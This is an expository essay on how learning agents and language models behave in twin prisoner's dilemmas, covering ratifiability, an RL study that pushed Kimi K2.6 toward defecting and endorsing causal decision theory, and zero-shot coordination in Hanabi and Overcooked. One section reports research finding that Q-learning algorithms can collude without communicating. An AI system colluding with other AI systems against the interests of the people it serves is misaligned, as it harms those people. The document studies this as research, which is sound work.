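Algorithms whose exploration falls to zero can end up cooperating or defecting, depending on early luck. Suppose both bandits choose at random for a set number of rounds and then commit to whichever action has done better. After one random round, the chance that both commit to cooperating is one in four. It falls exponentially as exploration gets longer, because accidental matches between their actions average out.

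With the payoffs used here, the condition for learning to cooperate is a − b > 1/2, where a is how often the partner cooperated in past rounds when the agent did, and b is how often it cooperated when the agent defected. EDT sets the same condition, but a and b are then the probabilities the agent believes rather than past frequencies. Douglas and colleagues also prove that if the two players' moves have zero or negative covariance, no prisoner's dilemma payoffs will make the bandits favour cooperation. A policy-gradient method can't learn from a deterministic policy that never tries its other move.

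### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove a more general result about *value-based* learners, such as the widely used Q-learning algorithm. These learners estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In most theory, that reward depends only on the situation and the action, but Bell and colleagues let it depend on the agent's policy as well.

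One example is a self-driving car that alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using that day, and careful driving may look better in the trial. But once a whole fleet is known to be careful, other drivers start cutting the cars off. The trial misses this reaction because it measures the effect of individual careful acts, not of a careful policy.

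Their main theorem concerns a learner whose estimates become accurate while it increasingly takes the action it rates highest. If the learner's policy converges, it must converge to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one that takes only actions that are best given that the learner is using that policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box always holds 5, and the closed box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of leaving the open box. For any fixed p, leaving the open box earns 10p and taking both earns 10p + 5, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, which earns 5. Always leaving the open box would earn 10, but no learner that meets the theorem's conditions can settle on that policy.

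The twin game has the same structure. If the shared policy cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p − 1 and defecting earns 2p, so only a policy that never cooperates is ratifiable. In any symmetric game where the opponent follows the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

Copies can still learn to work together in games where nobody gains by defecting. Bell and colleagues describe one in which both players earn 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a is ratifiable there, but so is always choosing b, so copies may settle on the worse of the two. (A policy of choosing a one time in three is ratifiable as well.)

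This is consistent with Oesterheld's argument that a learner that repeats what has worked well ends up following EDT. Such a learner follows EDT only for the correlation in its record, and when copies sample their moves independently, the record contains no correlation. Bell and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly had learners assign values to whole policies, or to whatever else the agent chooses, and such learners can find the policy with the highest payoff.

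The theorem has limits that matter for twins. It restricts where a learner can settle but doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle, and Bell and colleagues give other problems in which some learners never settle. It also requires enough exploration. A learner that stops trying an action may never find out that the action would give a higher reward. Without enough exploration, only a weaker condition applies, and every policy that always makes the same move satisfies it. Two copies that stopped exploring early could therefore go on cooperating indefinitely. The theorem also covers only value-based methods. Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to future work, although in the twin game the one-sided gradient leads to the same result.

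### Kimi K2.6 in the twin prisoner's dilemma

Large language models can reason about their situation as well as learn from rewards, so they might resist this pressure. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, published in August 2026, reports the results of training Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on games against itself.

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. They avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "twin". In one prompt, two stallholders at a one-day fair each decided whether to hold their prices or cut them. Another asked for a haiku and based the score on whether it mentioned a river. Some prompts used the payoffs of the twin game, while others raised the reward for defecting against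 a cooperator from 2 to 10. Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

At each training step, the model produced 16 responses to every prompt. The researchers graded each response by the average payoff its move would earn against the other 15, rather than against a single partner. They then subtracted the group's average grade to get the response's *advantage*. Training made responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

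Suppose that 8 of the 16 responses cooperate, with the payoffs of the twin game.

- A cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so its grade is (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15, or about −0.07.
- A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so its grade is (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15, or about 1.07.
- The group's average is 0.5, so cooperators have an advantage of about −0.57 and defectors of about +0.57.

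The gap between the two grades is 17/15, or about 1.13, in every group that contains both moves. It is slightly more than 1 because a response doesn't play itself, so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. If all 16 responses make the same move, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so training neither rewards unanimous cooperation nor penalizes unanimous defection.

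By the time training converged, at step 70, Kimi had shifted to defecting. Sample responses to the market-stall prompt suggest how its reasoning changed. At the first step, Kimi goes back and forth, notes that the other vendor will reason identically, names Hofstadter's superrationality, and holds its price, as it still does at step 35. At step 70 it mentions that the other vendor has the same weights, but concludes only that both will slash their prices, because slashing is better whatever the other does. Like Scott Buresh, it uses the similarity to predict the other player but not to compare its own two options. These are single samples, and written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's answer. If the samples are typical, training changed how Kimi used its belief about its partner but not the belief itself.

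### From defecting to endorsing causal decision theory

The researchers were more interested in whether the training would change the model's opinions. They asked Kimi a thousand times which decision theory is correct, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, Kimi moved from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24 questions, and moved the other way on 2. Only 3 of the 24 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while others involved predictors or several parties, or were purely abstract.

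When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where FDT is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes, before or after training. Kimi seems to have become more likely to argue for CDT without adopting a consistent view.

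The researchers say they have shown only that the effect is possible, in a very simplified environment that they designed to make it easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more varied multi-agent training, the push towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier, though there might also be far more of that training. Other training might easily override the effect. They have no good estimate of its size in practice.

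One reader asked in the comments whether subtracting the group's average grade caused the defection, since it makes universal cooperation look the same as universal defection. The reply was that raw grades would still push towards defection on average. Within a given batch, defectors still score higher than cooperators, and because the probabilities of the two moves must sum to 1, pushing both up by the same amount cancels out. Raw grades would mostly add noise, such as an occasional push towards cooperation from a batch in which everyone happened to cooperate.

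Another reader thought the method had failed outright because it lowered the average reward, by their figures from 0.95 to 0.001. Defenders of the study replied that the trained policy earns more than the original against any fixed opponent, which is what the method optimises. Both points are accurate, and whether the outcome counts as a failure depends on whether the trainer wanted a policy that does well against a fixed opponent or against itself. A trainer who wants the latter can use a team reward, and several commenters expected AI companies to do so when training groups of agents on a shared task.

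Defecting in this set-up need not reflect CDT. Some commenters who favour FDT thought that FDT would probably recommend defecting too. Whether it does depends on what the agent is choosing. If it chooses the policy that every instance follows, always cooperating is best, since each instance then earns 1. If it chooses only its own sampled move, and the other instance's move is sampled separately, the case for cooperating is weaker.

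The researchers make a similar point about EDT in a footnote. An agent that knows it cooperates exactly 90% of the time learns nothing about its twin from its own move, so under EDT it should defect. An agent that knows it always makes the same move, but not which one, can treat its move as a perfect sign of its twin's, so under EDT it should cooperate. Suppose instead that the agent thinks every cooperation rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It should then expect its twin to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. This makes r 1/3, which is below the threshold of 1/2, so under EDT it should defect.

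So the rewards favoured defecting, and a model could have learned to defect while still endorsing EDT. Kimi's opinions moved towards CDT anyway. One commenter suggested that CDT gives the simpler argument for defecting, and that the model may also associate CDT with defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If so, training on the moves also strengthened the arguments and opinions that usually go with them. Another commenter doubted that a model has a single real preference among decision theories, since it may play different characters or say what it expects the user to want. This would weaken any claim about what Kimi believes, but the shift in its answers would still need explaining.

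The study bears on the strict view that an agent needs an explicit model of dependence to cooperate with its copies. Kimi's early responses suggest that it had such a model and sometimes cooperated because of it, but having one did not protect that cooperation from a training method that credited each move separately. The identical deterministic bandits cooperate reliably without such a model because their training data contained the correlation.

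### Reciprocity and coupled learning

Learning agents may cooperate for reasons unrelated to shared policies. Two other mechanisms can produce cooperation, and neither requires the players to be copies.

The first is reciprocity in repeated games. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the agent's last move. An agent that defects once gains 1 now. If it then returns to cooperating, the partner defects in the next round and the agent loses 2. If the agent values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, cooperating is better when 2δ > 1. Here the number that must exceed one half is δ, which measures patience, and the link between the moves is causal because the partner sees what the agent did.

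An agent can learn this kind of cooperation in self-play. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues, because cooperating is the best response to a partner that retaliates. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning against itself can converge to the Pavlov strategy, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they didn't. Two Pavlov players cooperate steadily, and if one defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating.

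In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) note that agents which learn independently usually fail to cooperate in social dilemmas, even in repeated games where mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. The researchers train agents on histories long enough to show how a partner changes its policy between games. Their method credits each move with its later effects, including its effect on what the partner learns. Agents trained this way learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cooperate because their moves help shape the partner's future policy. This causal influence is impossible in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

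The second mechanism is harder to recognise because it needs neither memory nor retaliation. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study two Q-learning algorithms that repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma but keep no record of past moves. Each algorithm stores an estimated value for cooperating and another for defecting, and updates only the estimate for the move it has just made. Each also occasionally makes a random move, independently of the other. In simulations, the two algorithms still often spend most of their time cooperating.

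They do so in cycles:

1. While both cooperate, each algorithm's estimate for cooperating stays high. An occasional random defection against a cooperating partner pays well, so the estimate for defecting rises.
2. When one algorithm's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, it switches, and the other soon follows.
3. Mutual defection pays badly, so both estimates for defecting fall quickly. Neither algorithm now cooperates often enough to revise its estimate for cooperating, which stays near the value of mutual cooperation.
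4. Cooperating looks better again, and both return to it at almost the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The payoffs link the two sets of estimates, and the algorithms' errors then keep them moving together. In their game, each player can keep two dollars or put them into a pool that is multiplied by g and split equally. At g = 4/3, contributing gives the partner twice what it costs the giver, as in the twin game. Their analysis implies that, at this g, coupling can sustain cooperation between two algorithms that start with identical estimates if fewer than about 29% of moves are exploratory. Even then, some starting estimates lead to steady defection. The coupling disappears if the algorithms update both estimates at the same rate.

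This seems to conflict with the result that bandits which keep exploring at a constant rate never learn to cooperate. Those bandits probably fail because they average over their whole history, so the effect of any one run of matching moves fades as the record grows. Banchio and Mantegazza's algorithms give recent rewards a constant weight, so they can keep synchronizing their moves. Their behavior is also consistent with ratifiability, because they cycle and never settle on a policy of cooperating.

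We can tell coupled learning apart from a cooperative habit by stopping one agent from learning. Banchio and Mantegazza note that their algorithms learn the best response to any fixed behaviour, so if one algorithm stopped learning while it was cooperating, the other would learn to defect against it. An agent with a cooperative habit, by contrast, keeps cooperating after its training ends.

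## Whether trained-in cooperation counts as evidential or functional reasoning

Against its copies, the habitual agent plays exactly as an EDT or FDT agent would. Whether it counts as one depends on what it takes to follow a decision theory, and three standards give different answers:

- The *behavioural standard* requires only that the agent's choices so far match the theory's recommendations.
- The *counterfactual standard* requires that the choices would still match if the partner, the payoffs or the agent's information changed.
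- The *process standard* requires the agent to reach its choices by computing what the theory tells it to compute, such as a and b in the case of EDT.

### Choices and what explains them

Economists have a similar dispute. They describe people as maximising utility, but disagree about whether utilities and beliefs are real states of the agent or only a convenient summary of what the agent chooses. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first view "mentalism" and the second "behaviourism". They defend mentalism, largely by distinguishing the evidence for a theory from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Similarly, an economist may have only choices as evidence for a theory about beliefs.

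Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small apple, the guest takes the small one. No fixed ranking of the apples explains both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may want the host's approval. Dietrich and List think that only one of these explanations may be right even though both fit the choices, and that other evidence, such as the guest's answer when asked, could show which.

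A cooperative move against a copy is at least as ambiguous, since it fits EDT, FDT, altruism, habit, and a CDT agent that wrongly believes its move influences its partner's. All of these agents meet the behavioural standard for EDT, so that standard is nearly useless here. Dietrich and List's own test is more helpful. It is to accept the unobservable states that the best theory of the behaviour needs. The calculating agent's choices depend on r, so they are hard to predict without supposing that it estimates r. We can predict everything the habitual agent does by supposing only that it cooperates in games that look like this, so we have no reason to suppose that it estimates r.

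*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that Dietrich and List's position is unstable. They identify mental states partly by their roles, and the paper argues that hypotheses about such roles amount to hypotheses about which inputs produce which outputs. If so, the process standard adds nothing to the counterfactual one. The best-known argument that it does add something relies on an imaginary machine.

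### A table with every right answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who make an enormous but finite list of every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour. Their machine finds the conversations that begin with whatever the person has typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next line. It can answer anything sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

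A version for the prisoner's dilemma is small enough to build. If the payment and the gift are each a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, and the matching probability is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, there are 1,010,000 possible games. An engineer could work out EDT's move in each one and store the answers in about 126 kilobytes. The resulting agent would satisfy the counterfactual standard across all those games, yet it would make no comparisons when it played, because the engineer had already made them.

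Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though someone built it. He says the table is different because a programmer thought of each of its answers. The habitual agent doesn't fit either description well, since nobody wrote down its move but it has no method for working moves out. Training selected a policy by comparing scores, and the agent carries out that policy.

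*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument has some force in the prisoner's dilemma, since the stored table has no answer for a payment of 101 dollars and the calculating agent does. But for every payment within its range, the table gives the right move without doing any reasoning.

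### The chess program and its queen

A habitual agent may in some sense know that its partner is a copy, even if it doesn't represent that fact explicitly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could usually chase that queen around the board. But the program contained no explicit statement of that rule, and the tendency came from computations about other things.

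According to Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, a program can have such information without writing it down, sometimes in the order of its operations. A fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply needn't store the fact that the power supply works, because otherwise it would not have reached the capacitors. Similarly, once the score-reading agent has reached the instruction to cooperate, its score must have been above 0.75.

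Sometimes the information a rule depends on is partly in the surroundings. Directions made up of left turns, right turns and a parked car may lead to Cummins's house, but nobody could work out the address from the directions alone. Similarly, the habitual agent's rule leads to a payoff of 1 because the partners are copies, which is a fact about the agent's surroundings. The directions lead to the wrong house if the car moves, and the agent can lose 1 by following the same rule with a different partner.

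Cummins also distinguishes executing a rule from representing it. A program that executes "if it is early in the game, bring out the queen" does not believe that it should bring out the queen early, just as a rubber band does not believe that it should stretch when pulled. A belief must at least be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision by evidence. The habitual agent has no state about its partner that meets these conditions.

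This distinction also keeps the process standard from being too strict. The calculating agent represents a and b but only executes the rule for comparing them, and it needn't have an opinion about EDT. So Kimi's answers about which decision theory is correct are, at best, indirect evidence of how it chooses its moves.

The three standards give these verdicts on the toy agents:

| Standard | Calculating agent | Score-reading agent | Habitual agent |
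|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, against copies | Fits EDT and FDT | Fits EDT and FDT | Fits EDT and FDT |
| Counterfactual | Fits across new partners and payoffs | Fits while the payoffs and the meaning of the score stay the same | Fits only if the partner is always a copy and the payoffs favour cooperating |
| Process | EDT if it computes a and b, FDT if it reasons from a shared procedure | Neither, since it only compares a number with a cutoff | Neither |

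### Recovering a model from behaviour

Testing an agent under a wide enough range of counterfactual changes can reveal much of what it knows. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that perform nearly optimally after any local change to the mechanisms around them. Under some regularity conditions, such an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of its environment that affect its payoff. The bound on the model's error tightens as the agent gets closer to optimal performance.

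A copy's move is not an effect of the agent's, so the theorem does not apply directly to twins, but a similar method works. If the payment stays at 1 and the gift, g, slowly rises, an EDT agent cooperates once r × g exceeds 1. An agent that switches at a gift of 1.25 therefore has an r of 0.8. The habitual agent never switches, so there is no r to recover.

The method requires knowing what the agent wants, because an altruist that values each unit of its partner's payoff at 0.8 of its own also switches at 1.25. The million-entry table also switches at the right points, to the nearest dollar, so an agent may never use the model that an observer infers from its choices.

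Looking inside a network does not remove this difficulty. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) points out that decoding information from a model's activations shows that the information is available, but not that the model's behaviour uses it. To get evidence for the process standard, researchers would have to alter the state that represents the dependence and check whether the model's move changes as the theory predicts.

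### Six agents in six games

Several games are needed to tell the explanations apart, because a single cooperative move fits many of them. In the table below, C means cooperate and D means defect. The altruist is a CDT agent that values each unit of anyone else's payoff at 0.9 of a unit of its own. The score-reading agent's score is the share of test games in which the two players' moves matched. The CDT, EDT and FDT agents are selfish, believe the description of the game, and have not yet chosen a move.

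| Game | Habitual | Score-reading | Altruist | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | C | C | C | D | C (disputed) | C |
| Unrelated partner that tosses a coin | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Partner known to do the opposite | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Exact copy, known to cooperate | C | C | C | D | D | C (disputed) |
| Common cause only, moves match 90% of the time | C | C | C | D | C (disputed) | D (disputed) |
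| Exact copy, gift cut from 2 to 0.5 | C | C | D | D | D | D |

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the three theories in a way that explains most of the last three columns. Let U be the payoff, A the act, R the rule that produces the act, and O whatever the agent has observed. The agent maximises

- E[ U | do(A = a), O ] under CDT;
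- E[ U | A = a, O ] under EDT;
- E[ U | do(R = ρ) ] under FDT.

The new element is O, which CDT and EDT take into account and FDT leaves out.

**An exact copy.** Only the CDT agent defects, so seeing an agent cooperate with its copy rules out just one of the six.

With an unrelated partner, the habitual agent and the altruist still cooperate, while the others defect. The altruist cooperates because a gift of 2 is worth 1.8 to it, more than the 1 it gives up. The score-reading agent defects because it sees a score of 0.5, but some unrelated partners would mislead it. For example, a partner that cooperates 95% of the time matches a steady cooperator 95% of the time, even though r is 0.

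**A partner that does the opposite.** The moves are the same as with the unrelated partner, but this game catches a different mistake. If the score measured shared code instead of matching moves, an inverted copy would score almost as high as a true one, and the score-reading agent would cooperate and lose 1. (An altruist that used EDT would defect, unlike the one in the table, since defecting would be worth 1.1 to it and cooperating 0.8.)

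Suppose an informant who is never wrong tells each twin that the other will cooperate. As in Oesterheld's case of the postal worker, the news removes the correlation for an EDT agent, so the agent defects and expects a payoff of 2. An FDT agent compares rules for responding to the message. If the twins' shared rule is to cooperate, both cooperate and get 1. If the rule is to defect, the message could not have been true, and the twins would presumably have ended up defecting for 0. So the FDT agent cooperates. This choice is disputed because the agent gives up 1 unit of payoff after learning that its partner will cooperate. An EDT agent would also cooperate if it had committed itself beforehand to ignoring such news, as Oesterheld recommends.

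FDT's recommendation is less clear if the copy moves first and only the second player learns the other's move. The rule "cooperate if uninformed, defect if told that the copy cooperated" gives the second player 2 and the first player -1. An FDT agent that takes for granted that it is the second player will prefer this rule. An FDT agent that instead evaluates rules as if it could have had either role will cooperate, because this rule averages 0.5 and always cooperating averages 1.

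The case of the cousin with the family trait involves a common cause but no shared procedure. EDT, in its simple form, cooperates, and FDT defects. This follows a general principle in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) that FDT behaves just like CDT if nothing except the agent's own act depends on its decision function. Whether FDT defects is disputed, because the cousins may be partial copies.

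With a smaller gift, two cooperating copies get −0.5 each. The altruist defects because the gift is worth only 0.45 to it, while the habitual and score-reading agents keep cooperating.

An experimenter could tell all six agents apart without the exact-copy game or the opposite-partner game, but no set of three games would be enough. So the ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma, the case philosophers have argued about most, isn't needed to identify which of these agents is playing. An agent that had mistaken beliefs or had memorised the right answers could still pass for another.

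### The tickle defence

The disputed entries for EDT come from the tickle defence, which argues that EDT agents who know themselves well enough will choose as CDT recommends. The name comes from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in its little finger whenever the million is in the box. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, its choice gives it no further evidence about the money.

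The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has something that does the same job, namely knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer:

1. The gene can affect a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires.
2. So if the agent knows its beliefs and desires, it is equally likely to smoke with the gene as without it.
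3. Independence runs both ways, so the gene is equally likely whether the agent smokes or not.
4. Smoking is therefore no evidence of cancer, and EDT permits it.

The same argument applies to the cousins. Suppose both have the trait or neither does, with equal probability, and that those with the trait cooperate 95% of the time and those without it 5%. If a cousin doesn't know whether it has the trait, r is 0.81, so it cooperates. If it has noticed its own inclination to cooperate and takes this as proof of the trait, it expects the other to cooperate 95% of the time whatever it does itself. Then r is 0, so it defects, and EDT and FDT agree. *Is EDT correct?*, a question on an internet forum, asks whether EDT still really differs from a logical form of CDT after the tickle defence, and its author reports trouble constructing a case that separates them.

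The defence is harder to apply to copies. According to Khan, Eells assumed that the common cause does not work by changing the agent's decision rule, since whatever made the agent rational, such as its training and genes, would overwhelm any such influence. But a shared decision rule is what connects two copies. An agent may know all its beliefs and desires, and know that its copy has the same ones, without yet knowing what choice their shared rule will produce from them. Until it finds out, its choice is still evidence about its copy's choice.

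Richard Jeffrey's version focuses on what a person knows at the end of deliberation rather than on a common cause. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) quotes him on the prisoner's dilemma. Jeffrey thought that once a prisoner's preference has settled, the prisoner knows nearly as much about the other's choice as after acting. The act then adds almost no evidence, so defecting looks better.

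Skyrms doubted that deliberation would reach that point. His example was Newcomb's problem, but it also applies to twins. Let p be the agent's confidence that it will cooperate, and suppose that r is 4p(1 − p), so that its move is strong evidence of its twin's when it is undecided and no evidence when it is certain. At p = 0.5, r is 1, so cooperating looks better and p rises. At about 0.85, r has fallen to one half and the two acts look equally good. Above that, defecting looks better and p falls. The agent therefore gets stuck at about 85% sure that it will cooperate, unless it starts below about 0.15, in which case it settles on defecting.

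Huttegger answers that this agent stops thinking too soon. As long as its choice is still evidence about its partner, it can learn more by examining itself, even when the two acts look equally good. In his model, the agent keeps examining itself, the correlation fades, and in Newcomb's problem the agent becomes certain that it will take both boxes. Khan shows that the details of this process don't affect the outcome in Newcomb's problem, but can affect it in cases where each act looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* similarly objects that removing the misleading evidence guarantees agreement with CDT only when the right act is better whatever happens. According to CDT, defecting is such an act in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so neither limitation gives a reason to expect cooperation there.

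### A network that knows its training

Suppose a network uses EDT and learns that its training favoured cooperation with copies, but isn't sure whether the training took hold in games like this one. Every copy cooperates 95% of the time if it did and 5% of the time if it didn't. Each copy makes its own random draw.

| Confidence that the training took hold | r | EDT's move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | Cooperate |
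| 80% | 0.73 | Cooperate |
| 94% | 0.49 | Defect |
| 99% | 0.14 | Defect |
| 100% | 0 | Defect |

The more certain the network is that training made it cooperate, the less it can infer about its copy from its own cooperation. Once it is more than about 94% certain, EDT recommends defecting. If all the copies reason this way, they all defect, and their belief that they cooperate 95% of the time is false. The same happens at any known rate of cooperation above zero, so always defecting is again the only ratifiable policy.

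These figures treat the network's random draw as part of its choice, but Arif Ahmed's reply to Bas van Fraassen suggests an alternative. Van Fraassen imagined a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed answers that the agent's real option is then to try to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. A network whose output is a set of probabilities may be in a similar position. If its option is to settle the probabilities, then its copies settle the same ones, and an occasional slip is not evidence about the decision. The network can treat the probabilities as evidence about its copies until it knows which ones it will settle on, at which point it has nothing left to decide.

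Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for medical cases, but regards prisoner's dilemmas as realistic cases in which EDT and CDT disagree. EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting, and he thinks neither answer is obviously wrong. A plausible reason to treat the cases differently is that a smoker can feel the urge to smoke before choosing, while a prisoner usually has no early sign of where the reasoning shared with a twin will lead. For a network, though, a good record of its training could be such a sign.

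Schwarz reviews Ahmed's argument in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* and questions whether agents need this much self-knowledge. EDT requires an agent to choose the best act given its beliefs and desires, but not to know what they are. Schwarz also doubts that deliberation can supply the missing knowledge in time. An agent that is certain of its act can no longer evaluate the alternative, and if it is merely confident, the act is still some evidence. The table is consistent with this last point, since r is still 0.14 at 99% confidence. But with these payoffs r only has to fall below one half to change the network's move, whereas with Lewis's thousand and million it would have to fall below 0.001.

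Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise agents whose choices are influenced by something besides their beliefs and desires. Huttegger's result does not cover such agents. It holds only for agents that act with "integrity", meaning that their choices come only from their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they regard as correct. A network whose training adjusted its moves directly may not meet that condition. If hidden features of its weights influence its choices, its copies share those features, so its move can remain evidence about theirs however carefully it examines its reasons.

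Telling an agent about its training is therefore another way to distinguish these agents. An EDT agent may start defecting once it has a reliable record of its own cooperation. An FDT agent should keep cooperating, because it still compares what would happen if the shared rule produced cooperation or defection. The habitual agent also keeps cooperating, but only because it doesn't use the record when choosing.

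## Whether trained-in cooperation carries over to new partners and games

The habitual agent learned to cooperate by playing copies of itself. It may be unable to work with a different partner who is willing to cooperate, or it may keep cooperating with one who isn't. Researchers have mostly studied the first failure, in games where the players share every reward and nobody gains by defecting.

### Private conventions

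*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A policy trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as partner, settles on one of the nine because matching there earns the full 1. A second policy, trained separately with the same code, also settles on one of the nine, but probably a different one. Two such policies match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, while they would earn 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever.

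The same thing happened on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and together they build a stack of each colour in number order. A player can use a turn to tell a partner which of their cards have a particular colour or number. Hu and colleagues used a leading self-play method of the time to train twelve networks, from four designs with three random seeds each. The networks averaged 23.97 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another.

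Each network had developed its own code. One used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner treated the same hint as "play your second card". The meaning assigned to each colour is arbitrary, so a code that works perfectly between copies may be useless with any other partner.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, gives each player its own random relabelling of the colours during training. A code that depends on particular colours then fails even in self-play. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers but leaves the tenth in place, so the policy learns to pull the tenth. Training the networks to predict whether each of their cards was playable also helped.

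| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods' self-play scores barely differ. Some of the gap between networks probably comes from their different designs. Hu and colleagues had picked an earlier self-play agent because it did well across runs. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but only 9.15 with twenty members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent.

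Other-play's relabelling of colours didn't remove conventions that treat all colours alike. One network, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with agents from other training runs. The paper's method, whose basic version uses no conventions, narrowed that gap.

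These results limit how far logical dependence extends. Random seeds determined what each network's hints meant, so two networks with the same training code and reward were not near-copies, and one's hint conventions were little guide to the other's. Other-play restores the link between networks through the training procedure. Designers who all use it can expect one another's agents to pull the tenth lever, much as Hofstadter expected good reasoners to reach the same answer, but the agents pull it without forming any such expectation.

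### New partners in new kitchens

Later work has varied the training environment as well as the partner. Much of it uses Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained a policy only with itself in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. They compared it with two methods that train in a single kitchen, fictitious co-play and E3T. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a pool of partners saved at different stages of learning. E3T makes the partner's play partly random and adds a network that predicts the partner's actions.

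In 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen, both single-kitchen methods scored 0 with new partners, while the policy trained across kitchens still cooperated. E3T's ability to predict its partner evidently did not help once the kitchen changed. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent in a fixed kitchen learns sequences such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact", whereas one that sees many kitchens has to learn the structure of the task.

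Separately trained agents can also do well together by luck, if they all happen to circle the kitchen clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents from different training methods, and their policy still performed best. Eighty people also played with the agents in two kitchens that were new to this policy. The policy earned more with them than fictitious co-play did, but less than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. But the participants rated Jha and colleagues' policy the better partner, and it bumped into them less often than any other agent did.

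Varying the environment does not always remove private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) tested the same approach in a game where two players must meet at one of two goals. The agents coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with the paper's own method, which varies environments and partners together. That method also trains the agent to predict the game's next state, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

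In a study with 73 people, the new method scored highest of the six methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, though E3T was not among them. When the researchers removed the prediction task, scores with new partners fell. They could also estimate from the network's internal state how well trained its partner was, and the estimate improved as the game went on. The agent's behaviour also varied with its partner's level of training. In one situation, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but used the other pot with a novice to make sure that at least one soup got started.

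Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also report better play with unseen partners, including people. They create virtual variants of an existing environment by blocking off some of its states. These variants expose the agent to a wider range of imperfect partners.

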